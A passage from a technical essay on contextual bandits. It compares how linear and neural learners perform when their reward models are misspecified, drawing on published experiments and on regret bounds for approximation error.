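Marginal accuracy may still matter for decisions, because the six learners differed too little in it to show whether it correlates with regret. Their average marginal losses all lay between 0.128 and 0.130, while their joint losses ranged from 1.015 to 1.375. A linear agent would have widened the range of marginal losses, but none of the six was linear, and logistic regression was included only in the prediction tests. The ensemble with added random networks also had an advantage that a deployed learner would lack, because those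 networks came from the same distribution as the simulator's.

A second experiment, in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, used 100 dimensions and 30 random seeds and gave correlations of 0.73 and −0.01. The epinet had the lowest regret and used a small fraction of the computation that a large ensemble needs. All the learners were again neural networks. The public code, Google DeepMind's *The Neural Testbed*, accepts any learner that returns random draws from its predictions, so adding a linear one would take little work.

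A linear agent would be misspecified in the neural bandit even though the actions never change, because 50 weights and an intercept cannot match 1,000 separate rewards. It might still do well. The linear-share calculation showed that a wide random network is substantially linear. The bandit's temperature of 0.1 also multiplies the difference between the network's two outputs by ten before they are converted to probabilities, so an action whose outputs differ by 0.3 in the right direction yields a reward about 95% of the time. In a typical draw of the network, many of the 1,000 actions should reach that difference, and a linear agent needs to find only one of them. A simple experiment could test this conjecture.

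Osband and colleagues also varied the simulator, using seven activation functions and hidden layers of 5 to 100 units. The learners' regret remained highly correlated with their joint loss across a wide range of these simulators. This is good evidence about how neural learners rank in neural-network worlds, but it doesn't settle how they compare with linear learners.

### NeuralUCB and rewards with no linear part

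*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) includes a linear agent in its experiments. The paper's algorithm, NeuralUCB, adapts LinUCB to a neural network. It replaces the action's feature vector in the exploration bonus with the gradient of the network's prediction, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each weight. An action receives a large bonus if its prediction depends on combinations of weights that past data leave uncertain.

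In each of 10,000 rounds, the learners chose among four vectors drawn evenly from the 20-dimensional unit ball. Zhou and colleagues used three reward functions, where a is a fixed random vector and A a fixed random matrix:

- 10(xᵀa)²
- xᵀAᵀAx
- cos(3xᵀa)

The experiments used added noise with a standard deviation of 1 and repeated each run ten times. NeuralUCB, with a single hidden layer of 20 units, had substantially lower regret than LinUCB. LinUCB failed to learn on nearly all the tasks, including several made from real data.

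These reward functions are unusually hard for a linear learner. Each has the same value at x and −x, so for vectors drawn uniformly from the ball, the best linear fit is flat and explains none of the variance. For a wide random network with two hidden layers, the best linear fit explains about 60%. A learner that knew the flat fit exactly would have no reason to prefer any action. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a linear model explains none of the variance in reward, which is a more extreme case than a typical neural-network world.

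*Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2024) reports regrets for the same set-up. On the first reward, where choosing at random would give a regret of roughly 6,000, a newer neural agent finished below 1,000, about 1,200 lower than NeuralUCB. LinUCB did clearly worse than the neural agents on all three rewards.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of NeuralUCB that keeps its gradient features fixed at the network's random starting weights. This version is a linear learner with several hundred nonlinear features. It had higher regret than the full algorithm, so part of the neural agent's advantage came from learning its features during the task.

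### Bandits made from classification data

*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives exact figures for linear and neural agents on six classification data sets. In each round, the learner sees the features of one case, such as a mushroom, and chooses a class, such as edible or poisonous. It earns 1 if the class is right and 0 otherwise, so its regret is the number of mistakes. The linear agents have a separate set of weights for each class. Neural Thompson sampling draws each action's reward from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's prediction and whose variance comes from the same gradients as NeuralUCB's bonus.

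| Mistakes in 10,000 rounds (8,124 for Mushroom), from Zhang and colleagues | Adult | Covertype | Magic | MNIST | Mushroom | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 4,062 | 8,571 |
| LinUCB | 2,098 | 3,223 | 2,604 | 2,544 | 563 | 967 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 2,155 | 4,297 | 2,701 | 2,781 | 643 | 1,021 |
| Neural ε-greedy | 2,329 | 3,334 | 2,382 | 1,893 | 323 | 682 |
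| NeuralUCB | 2,062 | 3,012 | 2,033 | 2,072 | 160 | 339 |
| Neural Thompson sampling | 2,093 | 2,999 | 2,037 | 1,583 | 115 | 232 |

The advantage of a neural model varies greatly between data sets. On Mushroom and Shuttle, Neural Thompson sampling made less than a quarter as many mistakes as LinUCB. On Adult, which consists of census records, each made about 2,100 mistakes. These are not necessarily due to misspecification, because mistakes are counted relative to perfect classification, and the features may not contain enough information to achieve it. Regret in a simulator would exclude such unavoidable errors.

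A more flexible model class also did not guarantee better decisions. On Adult and Covertype, the neural ε-greedy learner made more mistakes than LinUCB, although its network can represent far more functions. Zhang and colleagues stopped training the kernel methods, which are also much more flexible than linear ones, after 1,000 rounds because they required too much computation. The kernel version of UCB had the lowest regret on Shuttle, with 167 mistakes, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it made 3,596, about 1,000 more than LinUCB.

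### A broader comparison

The results of Riquelme and colleagues are less favourable to neural networks. They ran about fifty versions of Thompson sampling and simpler methods on eight data sets, including some where a choice is not simply right or wrong. On Mushroom, for example, eating a safe mushroom earns 5, while eating a poisonous one earns 5 or loses 35 with equal probability. On Jester, the learner recommends one of eight jokes and receives the user's rating as its reward. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units.

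Their most successful neural method was Neural Linear, which separates learning features from estimating uncertainty. It works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict rewards from the data so far.
2. Treat the outputs of its last hidden layer as a new feature vector.
3. Fit a Bayesian linear regression to these features for each action, updating it after every round.
4. Choose actions by Thompson sampling from this regression.
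5. Retrain the network at intervals, and recompute the features of all past data.

The table gives regret as a percentage of what random choice would lose, averaged over 50 runs. The mean rank covers all problems, and lower is better.

| From Riquelme and colleagues | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Thompson sampling | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
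| Linear, greedy | 25.3 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 2.2 | 59.7 |
| Neural Linear | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Neural network, greedy | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Neural network, variational posterior | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |

Linear Thompson sampling had the best mean rank. It rarely had the lowest regret on a data set, but it was seldom far behind. Its weak point was Statlog, the source of the Shuttle data, where Neural Linear had about an eighth as much regret. The linear methods did best on Jester.

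The variational method approximates the posterior over all the network's weights with a simpler distribution. It had higher regret than the linear agent on every data set in the table, and several times as much on Financial. Its model class was much larger than the linear one, so much of the difference must come from its approximate posterior and incomplete training.

### The wheel bandit

Real data sets often require little exploration, so Riquelme and colleagues designed an artificial problem in which they could adjust the need for it. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. A safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except in an outer ring beyond radius δ, where one of them gives about 50. That action is different in each quarter of the ring. As δ approaches 1, the ring narrows and the learner has fewer chances to discover it.

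| Regret as % of random choice | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contexts in the ring | 75% | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 1.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 57.9 |
| Neural Linear | 1.1 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 52.6 |
| Neural network, greedy | 25.1 | 89.9 | 104.7 | 104.2 |

The greedy network often settled on the safe action, and when it did, it performed worse than random choice, which picks the best action in the ring one time in five. Neural Linear and linear Thompson sampling had similar regret, although no linear function can represent a reward that jumps from 1 to 50 at the edge of a ring.

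The linear agent succeeds because its model is wrong mostly where errors lose little reward. The reward of each risky action is highest in one quarter of the disc, so a linear fit slopes upwards in that direction and identifies the right action for each quarter. The agent also takes risky actions inside the ring, where the safe one is better, but each such mistake loses only 0.2 in expected reward. At δ = 0.95, a learner that always chose by quarter would have about 5% of the regret of random choice. In Riquelme and colleagues' experiment at that δ, linear Thompson sampling had 4.5% of the regret of random choice over the last 500 rounds. The wheel bandit therefore tests exploration severely, but it is only a mild test of how well the agent's model can represent the rewards.

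### Why accurate uncertainty can offset a poor representation

Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the accurate uncertainty estimates of linear methods help to offset their limited models. A linear agent updates its exact posterior after every round, so a single surprising reward, such as the first reward of 50 in the wheel bandit, changes the next decision. A neural learner takes a limited number of training steps at intervals, so it may act for some time on weights and uncertainty estimates that do not yet reflect the data it has collected.

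Two of their experiments support this explanation, because they vary the quality of the posterior while keeping the model class linear. The first compared the exact posterior with an approximation that keeps each weight's variance but drops the correlations between weights. With the approximation, regret as a percentage of that from choosing at random rose from 2.4% to 86.8% on Mushroom and from 34% to 74% on Covertype. Ignoring the correlations led the learner to explore many implausible combinations of weights. However, an approximation that instead drops the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix gave only 3.5% on Mushroom and 34% on Covertype.

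The second experiment used a linear model, fitted with the variational method that had done badly with neural networks. Its regret was compared with that of the exact solution to the same variational problem, which is available for linear models. More training steps reduced the regret, but the exact solution was always better. The amount of training affected regret far more than the variational approximation itself. Incomplete optimisation alone can therefore cause high regret, even when two learners share the same model class and target posterior.

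The size of the model class matters most early on. In a simple regression with d weights and noise variance 1, the estimation error after n observations is about d/n, once n is well above d. Suppose a linear learner has 20 weights and an approximation error of 0.4, while a flexible learner has 1,000 weights and no approximation error. Their total squared errors are about 0.4 + 20/n and 1,000/n, so the linear learner predicts better until n reaches about 2,450. In a bandit, the flexible learner's early losses remain in its total regret even after it becomes the better predictor.

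This arithmetic exaggerates the disadvantage of large networks, because regularisation and training can limit a network to fewer functions than its weights allow. Zhou and colleagues prove a regret bound for very wide networks that depends on an "effective dimension", a measure of how many independent directions the contexts occupy in the network's gradient features. This dimension can be far smaller than the number of weights. A neural learner still generally needs enough rounds to make up for the extra regret its larger class causes at the start.

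### Tuning, short horizons and near-linear problems

Researchers usually choose settings such as learning rates by trying several and reporting the best. Zhang and colleagues tried three exploration levels for each linear agent, but 20 combinations of settings for each of the two main neural agents. The best of 20 is more likely to look good by luck than the best of three. This could affect a close result, such as the one on Adult, but it can hardly explain the gap of 967 to 232 on Shuttle.

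A deployed learner cannot rerun its task under different settings. Riquelme and colleagues imitated this restriction by tuning each method on one data set and using those settings on all the others. The variational network's regret on Statlog was 12.6% with their initial guess, 1.9% when they tuned it on Statlog itself, and 25.3% when they tuned it on Mushroom. Tuning on Statlog also raised the regret of linear Thompson sampling in the wheel bandit with δ = 0.5, from 1.6% with the initial settings to 41.7%.

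The number of rounds can also determine which agent does best. The Financial problem, in which the learner chooses among eight stock portfolios, has only 3,713 rounds, and many of the methods explored too much at the start to benefit in the rounds that remained. The linear agents had another advantage, because Riquelme and colleagues constructed each portfolio's return as a linear combination of the stock prices in the context. A linear model is therefore well-specified on this problem, and its success is not evidence that misspecified linear agents do well.

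Results on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, show how much the design of a comparison can affect its outcome. Neural Linear had somewhat lower regret than linear Thompson sampling over 150,000 rounds in Riquelme and colleagues' experiment, and NeuralUCB narrowly beat LinUCB over 10,000 rounds in Zhang and colleagues' two-class version. But in the 20,480-round benchmark of the Neural Bandits software library, the linear agents beat the neural ones on Covertype and lost to them on Statlog, MNIST and the wheel bandit. The library's developers could not explain the exception. It may be due to chance, since they used a single random seed, or to different network settings or a shorter horizon than Riquelme and colleagues used.

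### What newer methods change

Later work has reduced the computation neural agents need. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) introduced Neural-LinUCB, which learns features with a deep network but calculates its exploration bonus from the last layer only. On Statlog, it took 783 seconds for 15,000 rounds, compared with 19,028 seconds for NeuralUCB, and had lower regret. All the neural agents in the experiment beat LinUCB. Li, Xu and colleagues reduced the computation needed for ensembles in *Scalable Thompson Sampling via Ensemble++*. In linear bandits with d features and T rounds, their method needs an ensemble size of only the order of d log T for regret guarantees comparable to those of exact Thompson sampling. They also extended the method to neural networks.

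In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, Anand and Liaw (2025) tested a variant of Thompson sampling that favours models with high predicted rewards to encourage exploration. Across eleven benchmarks, the variant generally beat ordinary Thompson sampling with linear and logistic models but tended to do worse with neural networks. In several of the neural tests, its performance deteriorated very quickly, while ordinary Thompson sampling remained far more competitive. They found that the extra optimism helps when posterior samples are accurate and hurts when sampling errors dominate. Sophisticated exploration is evidently not always worthwhile when the uncertainty estimates behind it are poor.

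*PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) takes a more radical approach and trains no network during the task. It uses a prior-data fitted network, a transformer trained in advance on many synthetic data sets from a broad range of processes. Given the history of a new bandit problem, this network predicts rewards directly, with no change to its weights. Like the marginal predictions for the two coins, its predictions combine randomness in the reward with uncertainty about the reward's mean. Tan and colleagues separate the two by measuring how much the prediction changes as they give the network more of the history, for example the first 2, 4, 8 and 16 observations. If the prediction is still changing substantially at the end, the learner's uncertainty is high, and the algorithm samples from a wider distribution.

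This method was tested on simulated rewards, eight classification data sets and data from Drink Less, a mobile-health trial. With its broader model, it substantially outperformed all the other methods on almost all the nonlinear problems, where a linear model is misspecified, and matched linear Thompson sampling on the linear ones. On the Drink Less data, its policy had the highest estimated value.

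The transformer reduces the risk of misspecification but does not remove it. Tan and colleagues prove a bound on regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior that generated the synthetic data sets, with an added term for errors in approximating the posterior. The bound does not cover reward processes that this prior excludes. For those, the learner is misspecified, just as a linear agent is in a nonlinear world.

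## Regret when the approximation error is bounded

Each experiment with linear and neural agents measured regret in one simulated world, so it gives little idea of how much worse a linear learner might do in another. Theorists instead assume only that the best model in the class is never off by more than a certain amount, and work out the largest possible regret.

### Uniform and average error

Theorists also call the worst-case misspecification level the uniform level. If each action has a feature vector a and a true mean reward μ(a), it is the smallest ε for which some weights θ satisfy

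|μ(a) − aᵀθ| ≤ ε for every action a.

A single badly predicted action is enough to make ε large.

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) uses a less demanding measure, the average level, which depends on the contexts the learner encounters. It is the root mean square, over rounds, of the model's largest error among the available actions. If a model is off by 0.01 in 99% of rounds and by 0.5 in the rest, its uniform level is 0.5 but its average level is only about 0.05.

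This measure averages over contexts but still uses the action with the largest error in each round. Averaging over actions too would make it much less informative. Suppose one of 1,000 actions has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. A model that predicts 0 for all of them has a root-mean-square error of only about 0.03, but it is useless for finding the action with the reward of 1.

### A needle in a haystack

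Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a small uniform error does not exclude such cases in problems with many steps, even though the model that predicts zero everywhere is off by 1 on the best action. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) gave the bandit version of the argument in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*.

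If one of k actions gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and there is no noise, a learner that tries the actions in random order finds the rewarding one after (k + 1)/2 trials on average. No learner can do better without information about which action it is. Features that allow an accurate linear model need not provide that information.

Suppose one action has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. Each action has a feature vector of length 1, and these vectors are nearly at right angles, so the inner product of any two lies between −ε and ε. A set of k such vectors exists if the number of features d is at least 8 log k/ε². If θ equals the feature vector of the rewarded action, the linear model predicts exactly 1 for that action and between −ε and ε for every other, so its error never exceeds ε. The same feature vectors work whichever action is rewarded, so they do not help the learner find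 it, and the learner must still try about half the actions.

More generally, suppose the learner must find an action within δ of the best, where δ is larger than ε. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some features this takes at least

½ exp[(d − 1)/8 × (ε/δ)²]

trials. If δ is a fixed multiple of ε, this number grows exponentially with d. With 1,000 features and δ = 2ε it is about 18 trillion. With 50 features it is only about 2, so the result matters mainly in high dimensions. If δ is as large as ε√d, the exponent stays below 1/8 and the obstacle disappears.

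### Learning from a few well-chosen actions

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that a learner can always find, in few trials, an action whose reward is within order ε√d of the best action's. The learner tries a small set of actions, fits a linear model to the results and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Choosing the set is difficult because, if all the tried actions point in similar directions, small errors in their rewards can cause a large error in the prediction for an action that points elsewhere.

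A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960 solves this problem. Let ρ(a) be the share of trials that go to action a, and let G be the sum of ρ(a)aaᵀ over all actions. The quantity bᵀG⁻¹b measures how far the prediction for action b extrapolates from the trials. The best ρ keeps this quantity at or below d for every action, and no ρ can guarantee a lower limit. If the limit is relaxed to 2d, the learner needs to try at most about 4d log log d + 16 different actions, however many are available. With d = 50 features, that is about 290 actions.

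The factor √d comes from the way errors add up. Let Δ(a) be the linear model's error on action a, so that the true reward is aᵀθ + Δ(a). A weighted least-squares fit to the trials gives a prediction for b that differs from bᵀθ by

Σ ρ(a) Δ(a) bᵀG⁻¹a.

Each |Δ(a)| is at most ε, so this sum is at most ε times the weighted average of |bᵀG⁻¹a|. That average is no larger than the corresponding root mean square, √(bᵀG⁻¹b), which is at most √(2d). The approximation error at b itself adds at most ε, so the prediction misses the true reward of b by at most ε + ε√(2d). The fit may overestimate the action it ranks first and underestimate the best one, each by up to this amount, so the learner loses at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)). With ε = 0.02 and 50 features, this bound is 0.44.

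A small example shows how the errors can reinforce each other. Suppose 50 actions each have one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and one mixed action has all 50 features equal to 1/√50. The single-feature actions give a reward of 0 and the mixed action gives 0.14. A linear model with a weight of 0.02 on every feature predicts 0.02 for each single-feature action and 0.14 for the mixed one, so its uniform error ε is 0.02. But a learner that tries only the single-feature actions sees only zeros, so it also predicts 0 for the mixed action and misses a reward seven times as large as ε. One more trial would reveal that reward here, but if each feature of a mixed action could be either plus or minus 1/√50, there would be 2⁵⁰ mixed actions, far too many to try.

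Supervised learning does not have this problem. Lattimore and colleagues note that if the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error after n observations is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the ε². Cases with large errors are rare, so they add little to the average. But a learner that makes decisions picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which is often one that the model overestimates.

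### The regret bound and a worked case

When rewards are noisy, the learner has to repeat its trials, and it should stop trying bad actions as soon as it can. Lattimore and colleagues use an algorithm called phased elimination:

1. Find a well-spread set, as above, among the actions still in play.
2. Try each action in the set in proportion to ρ(a), for about m trials in total.
3. Fit a linear model to the rewards from this phase.
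4. Drop every action whose prediction falls short of the highest by more than noise could explain.
5. Double m and return to the first step.

The fourth step makes no allowance for ε, so the algorithm may drop the best action. If it does, some action within 2ε(1 + 2√d) of the best remains. The same thing can happen again in later phases, and the number of phases grows with log n. Over n rounds with k actions, the regret is at most of order

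√(dn log k) + εn√d log n.

The first term is the regret from learning, and it shrinks towards zero when divided by n. The second term grows at least in proportion to n, so dividing it by n leaves a regret floor. If ε is known, loosening the fourth step removes the factor log n from the floor.

Suppose d = 50, k = 1,000, ε = 0.02 and the mean rewards differ by at most 1. Ignoring constants and the log n factor, the floor is 0.02 × √50, or about 0.14 per round, and the two terms are equal at n = (log k)/ε², or about 17,000 rounds. This point does not depend on d because both terms contain √d.

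| Author's own calculation, order of regret per round | n = 1,000 | n = 17,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning term, √(d log k/n) | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Floor, ε√d | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Separate average for each action, √(k/n) | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The last row is for a learner that ignores the features and estimates each action separately. Its model cannot be wrong about the means, so it has no floor. Its loss per round falls below the linear learner's floor after 50,000 rounds, and below the sum of the linear learner's two terms well before that. The floor therefore comes from the linear model and not from the problem, as long as the set of actions is fixed and small enough to try repeatedly.

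These figures show how the terms scale but are not a guarantee. At 17,000 rounds log n is nearly 10, and a floor ten times as high would exceed the whole range of the rewards. The known lower bound is also much smaller in this case. Lattimore and colleagues prove that some problem forces a loss of ε√((d − 1)/(8 log k)) per round for the first (k − 1)/2 rounds, which here means 0.019 per round for about 500 rounds. A simpler argument gives 0.04 per round. If every action but one yields a reward ε below what a flat linear model predicts, and the remaining one yields a reward ε above it, the best action's reward is 2ε higher than the others' and no features can reveal which action it is.

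Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026) use the bound in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, which considers contexts that depend on earlier ones, such as the successive positions of a robot. They delay the feedback to the learner until most of this dependence has faded, then treat the rest as a very small misspecification, which phased elimination can tolerate.

### Contextual bandits

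Phased elimination does not adapt easily to problems where the features of the actions change from round to round. LinUCB can handle changing features, but it can fail even when ε is small. In the first half of an example from Lattimore and colleagues, the learner has only one action available in each round, and its features alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The weights (½, −½) predict rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, while the true rewards are −ε/2 and ε/2, so the model is off by ε. LinUCB learns weights close to (−½, ½) from these rewards.

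In the second half, the learner chooses between an action with features (2, 1) and reward ½, and an action with reward 0. It predicts a reward of about −½ for the first, so it takes the second in every remaining round. However small ε is, the learner loses ½ per round if the first half is long enough. The features in the first half were tiny, so a tiny error in the rewards became a large error in the weights. Lattimore and colleagues fix LinUCB by adding a term proportional to ε to its exploration bonus, but this requires knowing ε.

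*Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) extended the theory from linear functions to any model class, including neural networks. Its algorithm, SquareCB, works with any regression method that predicts well as data arrive one at a time. In each round, SquareCB predicts the reward of each of K actions. It picks each lower-ranked action with probability 1/(K + γ × shortfall), where the shortfall is the gap between that action's prediction and the highest, and the top-ranked action with the remaining probability. A larger γ makes the learner greedier.

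The analysis rests on an inequality that holds in every round, whatever the predictions and the true rewards:

expected regret ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) × expected squared prediction error.

If the model class is off by ε, the squared error may never fall below about ε². The best γ is then of order √K/ε, and both terms of the regret bound are of order ε√K, which is the regret floor. Because γ stops growing, the learner keeps exploring indefinitely. With K = 10 and ε = 0.02, Foster and Rakhlin's formula for γ levels off at about 220, and an action that looks 0.1 worse than the best still has a 3% chance of being chosen in every round.

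The size of the model class affects only the regret from learning, so the floor is of order ε√K even for a network with millions of weights. For a linear class, ε√K is smaller than ε√d when there are fewer actions than features. With 50 features and ε = 0.02, ε√d is 0.14, while ε√K is 0.06 for ten actions and 0.63 for a thousand.

### What average error buys

Averaging over contexts can greatly lower the floor. The guarantees in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* multiply the same factor √d by the average level instead of the uniform one, and the learner does not need to know that level in advance. For the model that is off by 0.5 in 1% of rounds and by 0.01 in the others, the uniform level with 50 features gives a floor of 3.5, which is meaningless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average level gives 0.36. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) also obtains √d times an average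 level, even when the reward function changes from round to round.

If a learner spreads its trials evenly over K actions, its error on one action can exceed the root-mean-square error, again by a factor of up to √K, because all the error may fall on that action. For example, if only one of 1,000 actions gives a reward, of 1, a model that predicts zero for every action has a root-mean-square error of about 0.03, yet the learner misses the full reward. A low average error across actions is therefore reassuring only if there are few actions.

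*Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) treats the factors √K and √d within one framework. Its learner refits its model only about log T times in T rounds, on batches of stored data. For each context, it chooses probabilities that favour actions with high predicted rewards but still provide enough data to evaluate the other actions. D measures how difficult this is. For K unrelated actions, D = K. If the reward in each context is linear in d features, D = d, even if the weights differ between contexts. With a well-specified class of N models, regret is of order √(DT log N), up to logarithmic factors. Qin and Zhang extend their guarantees to misspecified classes with a uniform limit on the squared error. The form of their general bound suggests a floor of order ε√D, which would reproduce both √K and √d.

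They also consider an easier benchmark, which helps when there are very many actions. The learner is compared with the best way of spreading its choices over a fraction h of the actions, rather than with the single best action, and D becomes 1/h. With h = 1%, √D is 10 whether there are a thousand actions or a million. If one of 1,000 actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, the best 1% of actions average 0.1, so a learner that never finds the rewarding action loses only 0.1 per round against this benchmark.

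Qin and Zhang also bound the regret in each context in terms of the prediction error in that context. They suggest that such bounds could help guarantee the quality of treatment for every patient. But a patient whose history the model fits badly would get a weaker guarantee than the average patient.

### When only a few features matter

Dong and Yang (2023) found in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* that sparsity helps when only s of the d features affect the linear part of the reward, but that the learner may need many more trials. Lattimore and colleagues were only modestly optimistic that √s could replace √d in this case.

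Their first algorithm, for rewards without noise, lists every choice of s features with a fine grid of weights for each choice. It looks for an action for which two candidate models' predictions differ by more than 2.5ε, tries that action and discards a candidate whose prediction is inconsistent with the reward. Once no such action is left, any remaining candidate predicts every reward to within 4ε. The number of trials is of order (1/ε)ˢ times the number of ways to choose s features from d. With two relevant features out of 50 and ε = 0.02, this is 2,500 × 1,225, or about three million.

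A second algorithm uses least squares on a well-spread set of actions to fit the weights for each choice of features. It needs about 1,700 trials in the same case, ignoring constants, but its error is of order ε√s. Sparsity helps only when there are many more than 1,000 actions, because trying all 1,000 would take fewer trials than either algorithm.

Dong and Yang also prove that an error that grows more slowly than sε requires a number of trials exponential in s. A number polynomial in s/ε is enough for an error of order sε. This error is smaller than ε√d when s is below √d, so with 50 features, at most seven can be relevant. In a random neural network with independent normal weights, every input affects the reward, so these results don't help in such a simulator unless the researcher adds irrelevant inputs.

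### Worst cases and ordinary networks

The reward in the needle example is zero for every action but one, which makes it very unlike the output of an ordinary neural network. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, object that the example's features are uninformative, even though they allow an accurate approximation in one sense. They compare the example with earlier guarantees based on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each reward is still unpredictable from those before it. The needle example violates the assumptions behind those guarantees.

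The wide random networks for which the regret floor was calculated support this objection. With one hidden layer, the best linear fit has a root-mean-square error of about 0.52 standard deviations of the reward, and the uniform error is at least as large. With 50 features, ε√d is therefore at least 3.7. A learner that chose at random among 1,000 new actions in each round would lose about 3.24, so the worst-case bound does not rule out doing as badly as random choice. The calculated floor was only 0.46. In such a network the errors are independent of the linear fit, whereas in the worst case they prevent the fit from identifying the best action.

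Du and colleagues argue that their hard cases are not pathological. Random vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so almost any choice of features makes a needle reward hard to find. This argument doesn't show whether needle rewards are common, but it shows that good features alone cannot guarantee a loss below ε√d. A better guarantee needs an assumption about the rewards. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, assume that the best action beats every worse one by more than about ε√d, or 0.14 in the worked case. Regret is then about as low as with a well-specified model. Without such an assumption, the bound of Lattimore and colleagues is tight up to logarithmic factors when there are about as many actions as rounds.

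## When a wrong model still finds the best action

The bounds based on ε depend on a model's largest error in predicting rewards. But a learner only has to rank the best action first to choose well, and whether an error changes that ranking depends on where the error occurs as well as on its size.

### Accurate values and accurate decisions

*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two actions whose mean rewards are 20 and 18. The learner predicts each reward as a weight θ times a single feature, which is 3 for the first action and 1 for the second. The weight with the smallest worst-case error is 9.5. With that weight, the predictions are 28.5 and 9.5, and each is off by 8.5, more than four times the difference between the two mean rewards. The model still ranks the first action higher, as it would with any other positive weight.

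A much smaller error can reverse the ranking. Suppose two actions have features 1 and 1.02 and rewards 0.51 and 0.50. The best weight is 0.5, which predicts rewards of 0.50 and 0.51. Each prediction is off by only 0.01, but every positive weight, including this one, ranks the worse action first.

The second learner loses only 0.01 per round. A model with worst-case error ε can rank two actions in the wrong order only if their rewards differ by at most 2ε, because it can overrate the worse action by at most ε and underrate the better one by at most ε. This limit applies to a learner that already has the best-fitting weights, but a real learner has to estimate them, and its estimate depends on which actions it has tried.

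### A condition that ignores the size of the error

Banerjee and Gopalan look for problems in which a linear learner ranks the best action first whatever mix of actions it has tried. In their example, a weight of 20/3 fits the first action exactly and a weight of 18 fits the second. Without noise, the least-squares weight after n₁ trials of the first action and n₂ of the second is

θ̂ = [9n₁ × (20/3) + n₂ × 18]/(9n₁ + n₂),

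which is a weighted average of the two. It is always positive, so the first action always ranks first.

If the second reward were −3 instead of 18, the average could fall anywhere between −3 and 6.67. A learner that had tried the second action more than 20 times as often as the first would estimate a negative weight and prefer the second action, and it might then keep choosing that action indefinitely. The rewards would differ by 23, so a large difference between actions does not by itself prevent the learner from settling on the worse one.

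The same reasoning works for K actions and d features. Any d actions with linearly independent features have exactly one set of weights that fits all their rewards. Every weighted least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact fits, by a theorem that Forsgren published in 1996. If two sets of weights both rank an action first, so does any average of them. So the condition is that every exact fit ranks the truly best action first. Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of reward vectors that meet it the robust observation region.

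The true mean rewards of the K actions form a point in K-dimensional space, and the linear model can produce only the points on a d-dimensional plane. Least squares projects the true point onto this plane, in a direction that depends on how often the learner has tried each action. The condition holds if every such projection gives the best action the highest predicted reward, however far the true point is from the plane.

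When rewards are noisy, the true point must also lie strictly inside the region. Under this condition, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that ε-greedy has regret of order √T if it explores with probability 1/√t in round t. The average reward from each action approaches its true mean, so the greedy choices eventually become correct and only exploration adds regret. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner explores about 200 times. LinUCB's regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Neither bound contains the misspecification level, but LinUCB's is larger when the exact fits rank the best action first by a smaller margin.

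### A test with two features

Banerjee and Gopalan calculate the region for three actions with features (2, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 1). Suppose their mean rewards are 10, 12 and 11. For each pair of actions, exactly one linear model fits both mean rewards exactly.

| Author's own calculation | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean reward | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Prediction from the fit to actions 1 and 2 | 10 | 12 | −6 |
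| Prediction from the fit to actions 1 and 3 | 10 | 20.5 | 11 |
| Prediction from the fit to actions 2 and 3 | 4.3 | 12 | 11 |

All three fits rank action 2 first, so the condition holds. Even the best linear model has a worst-case error of 2.8, while actions 2 and 3 differ by only 1.

If the reward of action 1 drops from 10 to 3, the model's worst-case error falls to 0.67. But the fit to actions 1 and 2 then predicts 15 for action 3 and ranks it first, so the condition no longer holds.

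A learner might still succeed in this second case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose an ε-greedy learner mostly took action 3 and explored the other two equally often. Its fit would predict about 11.4 for action 2 and 11 for action 3, so it would switch to action 2.

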